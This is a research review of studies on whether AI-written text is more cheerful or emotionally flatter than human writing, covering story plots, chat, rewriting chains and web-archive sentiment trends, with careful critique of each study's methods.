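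Evidence from scientific prose shows no clear shift toward positive or negative emotion. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers published in 2022, with prompts that colleagues and students said they used for their own writing. The rewrites contained more anger-related words, but this is hard to interpret in technical text because a word list may count "attack" in a paper on computer security as anger. Papers from before ChatGPT used more trust-related words than later papers, but the comparison between originals and rewrites did not confirm this difference.

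Twenty researchers then compared 200 pairs of passages and, on average, found the rewritten versions clearer and more exciting. Prose can evidently seem livelier without a consistent rise in positive words, and a sentiment score would not detect that change.

### Conversations and replies

A model has more freedom in chat than in editing because it has no draft to preserve. Bian and colleagues had eight models play characters in simulated chatrooms and compared about 179,000 of their messages with about 320,000 from two collections of human chat. In one, TopicalChat, pairs of paid crowd workers discussed short readings on subjects such as politics, science and sport. In the other, PersonaChat, they chatted while playing assigned characters.

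By VADER's scores, the eight models were more positive than the people in both collections, except that messages from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), did not differ significantly from the human messages in TopicalChat (*p* = 0.971). The other reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, also scored lower than the six non-reasoning models. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning may weaken the positivity bias, but two models are too few to establish this, and they differ from the other six in other ways too.

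In a count of word types, the models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, but people used more emotional words overall. The simulated chats therefore scored higher on sentiment without being more emotional, and this seems to be partly because they left out conflict. In a separate test with the smallest Llama model, sentiment also rose as the chatroom grew from five participants to 32, which Bian and colleagues attribute to agents reinforcing each other's politeness.

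The size of the gap is uncertain, because VADER tends to score longer pleasant texts higher. A message with one "good" scores 0.44, but one with three scores 0.83, so if the models wrote longer messages, they would score higher even with the same tone. The subjects also matched only in part, because some conversations used topics from TopicalChat, while others used topics generated by the models or questions from debates. On the other hand, the comparison group was fairly cheerful, since it consisted of paid strangers making polite conversation, and people arguing on a public forum would probably have scored lower.

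In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change and gave them to four models: Gemma 2 (an open model from Google), Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task the model continued the post as if it were the author, and in the other it replied to the post. A classifier then labeled each text as neutral or as one of six emotions.

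Gemma flattened emotion in both tasks, especially in the replies. In every emotional category, it answered more than half of the Reddit comments with neutral text. When it continued the comments as their author, 34% of angry ones stayed angry and 38% of fearful ones stayed fearful, but only 10% of joyful ones stayed joyful. A substantial share of comments that began with another emotion turned angry. This shift towards anger is the opposite of a positivity bias, although it was unusual among the four models.

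These figures compare a model's text with the post it answered, without human replies to the same posts as a baseline. A calm person answering an angry stranger would also write less angrily, so some of the flattening may be politeness. Xu and colleagues also treat the classifier's probability for an emotion as a measure of that emotion's intensity. A classifier can assign a mildly irritated comment a probability of anger close to 1, so a lower probability doesn't always mean a weaker feeling.

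Bardol (2025) makes the strongest form of the claim that models resist negative language, based on a small experiment in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*. GPT-4 answered 52 questions, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. Few of the answers were negative, a pattern Bardol calls a "tone floor".

| Wording (52 questions each) | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
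|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Neutral | 8 | 38 | 6 |
| Positive | 26 | 25 | 1 |

However, the experiment measured the position each answer took, not its tone. GPT-4 rated its own answers, as instructed, by whether they took an affirmative, negative or neutral position. "Yes, that lump could be cancer" would count as positive, and "No, it's harmless" as negative. One of the negative wordings was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" An affirmative answer to that could mean either that the claim is dubious or that coffee does improve concentration.

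The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 58% neutral, 28% positive and 14% negative for the negatively worded questions, but these are the totals for all 156 prompts. The table's columns add up to 52 positive and 13 negative answers, while the text reports 44 and 21. Bardol also states that the user's wording made almost no difference on sensitive topics, yet on those topics 67% of answers to negatively worded questions were negative, compared with none of the answers to positively worded ones. Because of these inconsistencies and the lack of human answers for comparison, the tone floor adds very little evidence for a positivity bias.

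### Stories and happy endings

The evidence for a positivity bias is stronger in fiction, where a model can decide how things turn out. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films. They disguised the names and had GPT-4 write its own synopsis from each film's title, opening situation and genre. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then labelled 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses by how the main character's fortunes changed over the story.

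Two unhappy plot shapes made up almost a quarter of the human synopses but only 3% of GPT-4's. Plots in which the character's fortunes gradually decline accounted for 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while plots with a fall, a recovery and a final fall accounted for 9.3% and 1.7%. Steady rises were about three times as common in GPT-4's plots as in the human ones (13.0% against 4.4%). In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a character got into trouble and then recovered. This was also the most common shape among the human plots, so GPT-4 had exaggerated an existing human preference.

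Tian and colleagues also tracked the main character's feelings sentence by sentence. They had GPT-4 supply three adjectives for each sentence, then used a word list to convert the adjectives into scores for pleasantness and intensity. GPT-4's plots were more pleasant and less intense than the human ones, and the gap widened in the second half. Because GPT-4 chose the adjectives, its bias could affect these scores. The plot-shape result does not depend on GPT-4's reading of the stories, because people labelled the shapes.

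GPT-4 writes happy endings partly by default. When Tian and colleagues included story shapes in the prompt, the variety of its plots increased by 45%. They suggest that preference tuning may cause the default, but they did not test a base model.

The version of GPT-4 in that experiment dates from June 2023. Studies of newer models find related habits, though few measure sentiment. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed writing prompts from 10,272 published short stories and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' stories stated their themes and morals more explicitly than the human ones and had tidier, single-track plots. Human writers left their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous and moved around more in time. Using differences like these and no features of style, a classifier separated human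 from AI stories with an accuracy score (macro-F1) of 93.2%.

These results show a preference for closure, which overlaps with cheerfulness but is distinct from it, since a tidy plot with a moral can still be a tragedy. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports a similar preference for closure in characters. Models more often brought a character to a definite conclusion, while most human stories left some aspect of the character open.

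*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by how unpredictable a story's ending remains from one sentence to the next. Stories from leading models had the lowest tension of any collection tested, yet judges using a scoring rubric rated them above professional fiction. If developers used these ratings as a reward, tuning would favour stories with less tension.

Relationships between characters are more closely related to sentiment. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) maps these relationships as networks and finds that they are more positive on average, and hostile ties sparser, in science fiction written by models than in human stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, also lists happier and calmer plots among the known tendencies of models, but it cites Tian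 and colleagues for this, so it should not count as separate evidence.

Automatic scoring can make text appear happier than it is. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025) describes a system that generates stories for game levels to follow a requested emotional arc. Even when the requested arc fell steadily, most scores stayed above zero. The paper leaves open whether the model wrote stories that were too happy or the emotion classifier scored them too high. Studies that rely on human labels avoid this problem, which is one reason to give the film-plot experiment more weight even though its model is old.

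### News, hotel reviews and emotional range

Terčon and Dobrovoljc summarise two further comparisons with differing results. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) found less fear and anger in AI-written news than in human news. Among the Llama models, negative emotion increased with size, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, so the shortfall varied between models. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) found AI-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones.

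Models may also differ from people in how much their sentiment varies. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, built an AI detector on this idea. The detector has a language model rewrite a text in an unemotional style, then measures how much the sentiment changes. It changes more for human text than for AI-written text, as one would expect if AI-written text had little emotion to remove. They tested the method on news, essays, academic papers, online comments and programming code, with models that included GPT-5.2.

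This is consistent with flattening, but it could also happen because a model changes fewer words when it rewrites model-like prose, which would make every measured property move less. The method also doesn't measure direction, since a uniformly cheerful text and a uniformly dull one could both be stable.

### What decides the direction

| Genre and task | Study | Models | Meter | Result for model text |
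|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, editing | Abdulhai and colleagues | gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, Claude Haiku | NRC word list | More positive and more negative words; larger rise in positive |
| Arguments, improving | Huber and Niklaus | Llama 3.1 | Sentiment scores | Slightly less positive in English, more positive in German |
| Scientific passages, polishing | Miletić and Falk | GPT-3.5 | Emotion word counts | Mixed |
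| Simulated chat | Bian and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4o and o3 | VADER | More positive, except o3 against TopicalChat |
| Climate posts, continuing or replying | Xu and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3 and 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Emotion classifier | More neutral than the original posts |
| Questions in three tones | Bardol | GPT-4 | Model's rating of its own position | Few negative answers; no human comparison |
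| Film plots | Tian and colleagues | GPT-4 | Human labels and a word list | Happier endings, less intensity |
| News | Terčon and Dobrovoljc, on Muñoz-Ortiz | Llama and others | Emotion categories | Less fear and anger |
| Hotel reviews | Terčon and Dobrovoljc, on Markowitz | ChatGPT | Emotional content | More emotional |

How much freedom a task allows explains some of this pattern. The clearest positive bias appears in film plots and simulated chat, where the model chose what happened or what to say. Editing starts with an argument that already has a position and some objections, and the average change in tone is smaller or less consistent. The summaries discussed in the previous section, which became more neutral with tuning, also had a source text to follow.

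No experiment here varied only how much freedom the models had. Xu and colleagues came closest by having the same models continue and reply to the same posts. The continuations generally showed more anger and fear than the replies. Writing in an angry author's voice is a different social task from answering that author, and the models' tone changed with the task. This suggests that much of a model's calm is tied to its role as an assistant and does not extend equally to everything it writes.

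Genre matters partly because human sentiment varies by genre. A model that wrote everything at a sentiment of 0.2 would look cheerful beside human news at −0.1, roughly normal beside student essays at 0.13, and flat beside enthusiastic product reviews at 0.5. But a fixed tone can't be the whole explanation, because it would not make AI hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. In some genres, models seem to learn the convention and overdo it, as GPT-4 did with the most popular plot shape.

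The choice of sentiment measure can change the result for the same text. Counting positive and negative words separately shows when both increase, which a single average can hide. VADER may also score a polite reply such as "That's a great point, and a balanced approach would help" as positive because it contains words VADER rates highly, while an emotion classifier may label it neutral because it detects no joy. The chat results and the climate results may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

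The evidence is less clear on whether newer models are less cheerful. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, and GPT-3.5, the original GPT-4 and the early Llama models are several generations old. The lower scores of the two reasoning models hint at a change, but the story studies from 2026 still find low tension and tidy endings in much newer models. To establish a trend, someone would need to give the same prompts to a long series of models and score the results with the same measure, which nobody has done.

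Results for superseded models still matter for training data. A company can withdraw a model, but the model's reviews and articles stay online, where a crawler can collect them years later. A corpus gathered in 2026 may contain text from several generations of models, and its tone may not match the newest model's.

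## Rewriting chains: what happens when models pass text to one another

Text that stays online can pass through several more models before a crawler collects it. A local news site might use one to shorten the restaurant's closure notice, a newsletter might use another to rewrite the short version, and a travel site might use a third to expand that into a post about the neighbourhood. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such reprocessing becomes more likely as AI-written text spreads. If each rewrite is slightly more cheerful than the last, online text can become more cheerful without the retraining that model collapse requires.

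### Fifty rewrites in a row

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this with an experiment based on the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The six models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The 20 starting texts, all written by humans, were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, chosen to cover a wide range of sentiment, toxicity, reading difficulty and length.

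At each step, the model received only the previous step's text and a fixed instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps. Each starting text was used for five chains with each model on each task, giving 100 chains per model-task combination and 1,800 in all. Perez and colleagues scored sentiment with VADER.

In one of the starting comments, the writer told another user "you are no friend of mine" and called that person an arrogant, hypocritical "blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased the comment 50 times, the text still ended the friendship and gave reasons, but in the calm language of a formal complaint. The inspiration chain ended in a short sermon on empathy and authentic relationships, and the continuation chain ended in a eulogy for a dead friend. Continuation is an extreme case because each model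 passes on only the passage it has added, so the second model receives none of the original comment.

### Where a chain comes to rest

For each model and task, Perez and colleagues compared the sentiment of the starting texts with the sentiment at the end of the chains and fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The slope *s* is the share of the original differences between texts that survives, so the strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, every text ends where it began, and if *s* is 0, every text ends at *I*. The resting point, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, is the value the line leaves unchanged. It satisfies *x* = *I* + *sx*, so it equals *I*/(1 − *s*).

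Suppose *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5, so the resting point is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A text that starts at −0.8 moves to 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.1. The next two rounds bring it to 0.25 and 0.425, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. A text that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.7 in the first round. The average of the two texts rises from 0 to 0.3 in that round, while the gap between them shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8. A resting point above zero can therefore produce both a positivity bias and flattening.

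Each round of this formula represents a chain of 50 rewrites, so reaching 0.425 would take 150 rewrites, three times as many as in any chain in the experiment. The resting point is an extrapolation. To test it, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten steps and found that the texts after 50 steps had moved in the predicted direction. The extrapolation is least reliable where the pull is weak. With *I* at 0.02, raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.97 moves the resting point from 0.2 to 0.67.

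### Freer tasks end more positive

Rephrasing largely preserved the original spread of sentiment. The resting point, the level toward which sentiment moved over repeated rewriting, was more positive in the two freer tasks than in rephrasing, by 0.11 to 0.47 for taking inspiration and by 0.09 to 0.45 for continuing (95% credible intervals, on VADER's scale from −1 to 1). Across the four measured properties combined, the freer tasks also moved text more strongly toward its resting points.

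Because these tasks differ in more than the freedom they give a model, Perez and colleagues told the smaller Llama model to take inspiration from a text while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". The pull toward the model's own habits grew stronger as it was given more freedom, except on length, which is the best evidence that these habits show more when the source text is less of a constraint.

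Unlike the other models, the Llama 3 models produced final texts that split into two groups by sentiment, which a single resting point describes badly. If half the texts ended near 0.9 and half near −0.9, the fitted line could place the resting point near 0, where there would be hardly any texts. The smaller Llama model had a lower resting point than four of the other five models, but this may only mean that more of its chains ended in the lower group. VADER tends to give long texts extreme scores, which may exaggerate the split.

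The experiment had no human chains for comparison, and some of its starting texts were unusually negative because they were chosen to cover the full range of tone. A chain that starts from a furious comment and drifts to the mildly positive tone of ordinary human writing will score higher at the end without being unusually cheerful. The results show that texts became more positive under the freer instructions, but not how the final texts compare with what people would have written.

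### What the base models imply about tuning

Perez and colleagues also ran chains with the base versions of Mixtral-8x7B and the larger Llama 3. Tuning changed the length and reading difficulty at which the chains settled, but they saw no clear shift in sentiment. They suggest that developers' filtering of training data may already have given the base models a tone that people like.

The tuned models did not settle clearly higher than the base models, which counts against preference tuning as the main cause of the positive drift. The result also fits Marks and Vollberg's preliminary finding of a positive lean in one base model. If the lean does come from the training corpus, removing all cheerfulness from the preference data would still leave a somewhat cheerful model.

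The evidence is thin, though. It covers two models, and the main experiment's estimates of the difference between any two models had intervals about 0.5 wide, so a comparison this small could easily miss a shift of 0.2. The tuned versions had gone through supervised training as well as preference tuning, and the two stages could have had opposite effects. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so one told to rephrase a text may carry on writing instead. That is a freer task, and freer tasks ended more positive, which would raise the base models' scores and hide an effect of tuning. Meta's experiment with heart reactions remains better evidence that tuning can add cheerfulness, though the chains suggest that some of it may have been there before tuning.

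### Bad news can survive in a softer tone

An earlier study appears to contradict the positive drift. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used in chains of human participants. ChatGPT summarised each story, then summarised its own summary, for three steps in all, and coders recorded which details survived. Each experiment had five such chains.

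Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT a story in which a woman flying to Australia is moved to business class but sits near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the negative details than of the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. Some details were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping or robbing her, and ChatGPT mostly interpreted these negatively. In another experiment, it strongly favoured a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles over neutral facts about the shoe. People had shown the same preferences in the original studies, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT picked them up from human writing in its training data.

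They measured which facts survive, while Perez and colleagues measured how the text sounds. A summary of the closure notice could keep the rent increase, drop the eleven happy years, and still describe the closure warmly. The tasks also differ, since a model shortening a story must leave things out, while one continuing a story can take it in any direction. Both findings can be true, so a rising sentiment score is weak evidence that bad news has disappeared. However, the summarizing study tested only one early model on a handful of stories.

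### Chains with newer models

In the closest recent replication, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found mixed results. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. At every step, they told the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. They used another prompt to have a language model rate the emotional tone from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral.

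In one experiment, five posts announced the same new job with increasing excitement. They began mildly to clearly positive, at 5.1 to 6.1, and ended at 3.0 to 4.9. This is flattening, with no sign of growing cheer. A second experiment used posts about a job change that each expressed one strong emotion:

| Emotion in the post | Start | After 100 steps | After one more step, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
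| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 3.67 |
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 | 5.14 |
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 | 5.93 |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 6.81 |
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 6.80 |

In the second experiment, the negative posts became less negative while the positive ones barely changed, so the average rose from 3.5 to 4.4. It is unclear why positive feeling faded in the first experiment but lasted in the second. Several posts in the first set mixed excitement with worry, and the model may have treated a single dominant emotion as one of the important parts.

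The largest change came when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share the final text with a human reader (last column). After 100 steps between agents, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. After this step only 27% did, and most of the others had become hopeful. (The paper gives two values for anxiety after 100 steps, 2.05 and 2.55, and two for disgust, 4.09 and 4.93, but the rise is large either way.) Most web writing is for people, so a chain of web rewrites would repeat the human-facing step every time, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara applied it only once. Their relay chains may therefore understate how positive such text would become, though testing one model and one pair of prompts isn't enough to establish this.

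Their chains also show that bad news can disappear for reasons unrelated to tone. In a news article about library renovations, a councilman warned of cost overruns. Of the people who read the chain's final version, 1% could identify him and 2% knew how many jobs the project would create, so the chain had lost both the bad detail and the good one. In another experiment, ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten ended at almost the same moderate level of confidence, so readers could no longer tell from the wording how sure the original writer had been.

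### Conversations between models

Models also respond to each other in conversation, where they have less need to preserve a text than when rewriting it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style specific to that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, some shifted their partner's style towards their own much more than others did. A mixture of models online may therefore not settle into a single tone.

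Ko and Geiping also discuss the best-known case of runaway positivity, which Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual symbols with almost no words. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds slightly more warmly than the other did. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that conversations by four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, also reached this state within their first half. These conversations show that small biases can compound, but few web pages come from two chatbots talking without human input.

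Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is closer to ordinary web writing, and it is mostly neutral. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from January to May 2026. They found that 80% of posts were neutral, 12% positive and 8% negative. They describe the main pattern as neutralisation, because 53% of replies to negative content were neutral and only 30% were negative. But 54% of all comments were neutral, so negative content received about the usual share of neutral replies, and it received more negative replies than average (30% against 20%). Positivity declined within threads, from 28% of first replies to 19% of deeper ones.

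*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) likewise found mostly neutral posts on Moltbook, with happiness concentrated in greetings and offers of help. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that the agents interact only weakly, and that many posts share a style without building on one another. Moltbook is therefore a poor test of the effects of repeated rewriting.

### What changes when people take part

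Nearly all these chains lack human editors, who might restore a missing fact, reject an overly enthusiastic draft or stop the chain. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can change how the stories in a chain develop. Over 25 rounds, participants in a grid of 25 positions chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every grid began with a story about John, whose cat was playing with his missing key. The human-only grids kept John, the cat and the key to the end. When GPT-4o filled the whole grid, the stories drifted towards dreams and the cosmos and became less varied. Stories in mixed grids became more varied over time and were the most diverse by the end. The researchers did not measure tone, so it is unknown whether people would also limit a drift towards cheerfulness. *What Is the Role for Humans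 in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses a design that could test this, in which a person does one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and a model does the rest.

The experiments also use the same instruction at every step, whereas a real text might be summarized, translated and turned into a sales pitch. Nobody knows how many times a typical page is rewritten, although 50 times in a row must be rare. Short chains may be enough for some effects, since Acerbi and Stubbersfield saw most of the change in the first summary.

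On the web, earlier versions of a text usually stay online. In the worked example above, the text's sentiment rose from −0.8 to 0.425, but the average of all four versions is −0.06. People also keep publishing new writing about events that no model has yet described. The tone of the web therefore depends on how many copies of each version exist and what else people publish, whereas a chain experiment measures the tone of the latest copy.

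## Web archives: has online writing become more cheerful?

To find out whether the web's tone has changed, researchers need ordinary pages from before and after people began writing with chatbots. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. Dolezal and colleagues, two of whom work at the Archive, used these copies to test whether the web becomes more positive as AI-written text spreads.

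### From archived page to sentiment score

The study sampled web addresses that the Archive had first saved in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. The researchers aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, took at most one from any host, and skipped pages deep inside a site. They used software to remove menus and footers from the earliest saved copy of each page, then kept the longest paragraph. They dropped the page if that paragraph was not in English or had fewer than 100 words, a minimum that would exclude short texts such as a restaurant owner's 13-word closure notice.

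Because each host contributes one page, a dog walker's website counts as much as a national newspaper's. The results therefore describe websites and may differ from what people spend their time reading. The dates are also approximate. If the Archive first found a page from 2015 in 2024, the page counts as new in 2024, which makes the AI share for that year look too low.

Two classifiers then scored each text. Pangram v3, a commercial AI detector, estimates what fractions of a text are AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written, and Dolezal and colleagues added the first two fractions together. The sentiment classifier described in the opening section labelled the first 500 characters of each text, or roughly 80 words. The researchers then checked whether months with more AI text also had a larger share of positive pages.

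### What they found

By the first half of 2025, Pangram classed about 35% of newly archived sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The monthly AI score and the share of positive pages had a correlation of 0.56 (*p* = 0.0003). Pages with AI-written text had an average positive score of 0.7042, about twice the 0.3400 for other pages. The paper doesn't make clear whether these scores are shares of pages labelled positive or average probabilities of that label. The scores also combine generated and assisted pages, so they can't show whether light editing by a model makes a human draft more positive.

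404 Media's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* described the internet as becoming "aggressively positive". But Dolezal and colleagues' monthly measure counts only positive pages, and they give no separate figures for neutral and negative ones. Positive pages may have replaced neutral pages, such as product specifications, or negative ones, such as complaints. There would be less bad news online only if they replaced negative pages.

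They tested six common beliefs about AI text in all, each with a survey question and a monthly measure:

| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | Respondents leaning towards agreement | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing feels sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of positive pages | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
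| Factual errors become more common | 75.1% | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text gets longer and says less | 60.7% | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for tone and range of ideas were statistically significant. Most respondents agreed with all six statements, including the four that the web data did not support, so their agreement is weak evidence about tone. People also tend to agree with statements in agree-or-disagree surveys, and this survey asked about "sanitized" and "artificially cheerful" writing in a single question. Across the six items, people who rarely use AI agreed more often than regular users (88.3% against 76.2% of those who took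 a side). The 72% figure shows that the impression of a more cheerful web is widespread, but it may come partly from people's views of AI.

The non-significant results don't show that those beliefs are false. The test for factual errors was especially small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, covering roughly 250 websites according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. That is seven or eight a month, too few to detect a moderate rise in errors.

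The error check also can't detect missing information. The chatbot's version of the closure notice leaves out the rent increase, but nothing in it is false, so a fact-checker would find no errors. If models made the web more cheerful by leaving out bad news, this measure could stay flat.

### How much could AI text raise the average?

Suppose a share *a* of pages is AI-written, with an average positive score of *m*, and the human pages average *h*. The average for all pages is then

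(1 − *a*)*h* + *am* = *h* + *a*(*m* − *h*).

With the study's figures, the average is 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.364, or about 0.47, a rise of about 0.13 if human writing stays the same. If these averages are read as shares of pages, about 47 pages in 100 are positive instead of 34. Across the whole web, where about a quarter of pages contain AI text, the same gap would add about 0.09.

The calculation assumes that AI-written pages are as likely to replace gloomy human pages as cheerful ones, or that they are added without replacing any. If they replaced only human pages as cheerful as the AI-written ones, the overall average would stay at 0.34. The remaining human pages would have to average about 0.14, because most of the cheerful ones would be gone.

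A monthly average for human pages alone would help separate these cases. It would stay near 0.34 if human writing had not changed, and fall sharply if models had taken over the cheerful part of it. Dolezal and colleagues give only one human average for the whole period. The positive correlation, though it has its own problems, is evidence against full replacement, which would not have raised the overall share of positive pages as the AI share grew.

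One problem is that the monthly correlation between the AI share and the share of positive pages is surprisingly weak, at 0.56. If the AI share rose steadily from zero in late 2022 to 35% in May 2025, and the gap in tone between AI and human text stayed constant, AI text would push the share of positive pages up smoothly and the correlation would be close to 1. For it to be only 0.56, something else must have moved the share of positive pages by about six percentage points in a typical month. Random sampling could explain this much movement only if each monthly sample contained about 70 usable pages.

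If the samples were larger than that, the tone of human writing or the mix of websites probably varied from month to month. A changing mix would be a particular concern, because more shops and fewer news sites in the later samples could raise the positive share without any change in how people or models write. The slope of the relationship would also help, since it should be near 0.364 if AI text accounts for the change, but the paper gives only the correlation.

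### Two series that rise together

The AI share rose for most of the study, so it would correlate with anything else that grew over the same period, such as the number of electric cars on the road, even if neither affected the other. The web may have become more positive for an unrelated reason, or the Archive may have begun to find more commercial sites.

The *p*-value of 0.0003 doesn't address this, because the test treats the months as independent. When a series changes slowly, each month largely repeats the one before. If the correlation between neighbouring months were 0.8 in both series, the study's 33 months would contain about as much information as seven independent ones, and the *p*-value for a correlation of 0.56 would be nearly 0.2. If neighbouring months in the tone series were less correlated, less information would be lost.

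A better test would be whether tone rose most in the months when the AI share rose most. Another would be to extend the series back several years, to see whether positivity was already rising before ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues ran neither test, and their sample includes only four months before ChatGPT's release. They are working with the Archive on a continuing monitor, which could make the first test more informative.

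The other measures (links, compressibility and similarity of style) came from the same archive over the same months, and none correlated significantly with the AI score. So the correlation for tone is not simply what every measure of these pages would have shown. The gap in tone between AI-written and human pages is better evidence than the trend, since it doesn't require the two series to move together. But most AI-written pages date from the later months, so a general rise in cheerfulness could inflate a gap calculated over the whole period. Comparing the two groups within each month would remove this problem.

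### Cheerful models or cheerful kinds of page?

People may use chatbots mostly for kinds of writing that were already cheerful, such as company blogs. This could, in principle, explain the entire gap between AI-written and human pages. Suppose 90% of promotional pages and 20% of other pages are positive, regardless of who writes them. If 72% of AI-written pages and 20% of human pages are promotional, then 70% of AI-written pages and 34% of human pages will be positive, as in the study. If 35% of all pages are AI-written, models would have to write about two-thirds of promotional pages and one in six of the rest.

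AI use varies widely between some parts of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 29.5% of pages on .com domains contain AI text, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. The share is highest on sites with the fewest links from other sites, a group that includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Sampling one page per host gives these small sites a lot of weight. But a domain ending is a poor guide to genre, and .gov and .edu pages are a small part of the web.

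Testing this explanation would require labeling each page by genre and comparing AI-written and human pages within each genre. Dolezal and colleagues report no such comparison. In the controlled experiments described earlier, models wrote more positively than people in some genres but not in others, so genre probably explains part of the gap and the models' own positive bias another part. If each accounted for half, the models' bias would raise the overall average by about 0.06.

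Genre matters less when asking whether the web has become more cheerful. If chatbots make promotional pages so cheap that companies publish many more of them, the average page will become more positive, even if each AI-written advertisement sounds just like a human one. Making models less cheerful would not solve this, because it would not reduce the number of advertisements.

### What the classifiers may get wrong

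The sentiment classifier was trained on about 124 million tweets, so it may mistake a company's polite phrases for enthusiasm. Models tend to write more politely than people, so this error may inflate the scores of AI-written pages more than those of human-written pages.

The simplest check would be to have people rate the tone of a few hundred pages without knowing who or what wrote them. Running a second sentiment tool would take less work, though it might share the classifier's tendency to score polite language as positive. Dolezal and colleagues report neither check. They also scored only the start of each text, so the result may partly reflect how models open a paragraph. Scoring a later passage from the same pages would show whether the positive tone continues.

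The AI detector raises a similar concern, because it might mistake cheerful human marketing for AI writing. But Pangram found almost no AI text in the study's early months, before ChatGPT, when human marketing was already common, so it can't have been flagging much of it. Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains* provides a similar check using an open version of Pangram, which flagged 1.09% of .com pages and 0.41% of .gov pages for January 2021. This suggests that the detector flags commercial writing slightly more often, but the difference is far too small to account for a 35% share.

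In tests for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open version wrongly flagged more .com pages as AI-written than a rival detector, Binoculars, did, but fewer .gov and .edu pages. Human style may also have changed since 2022, as people pick up phrases from chatbots, so a low error rate on older pages does not guarantee a low rate on new ones.

The early months also can't show whether the detector misses plain-sounding AI text. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Pangram v3 failed to recognise text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two OpenAI models not tuned to be chat assistants, so it may detect the style of chat assistants more than machine-written text in general. If it catches cheerful AI pages more easily than plain ones, some plain AI pages will be classed as human, and the measured gap in tone will be too large. Errors unrelated to tone would instead mix the two groups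 and make the gap too small.

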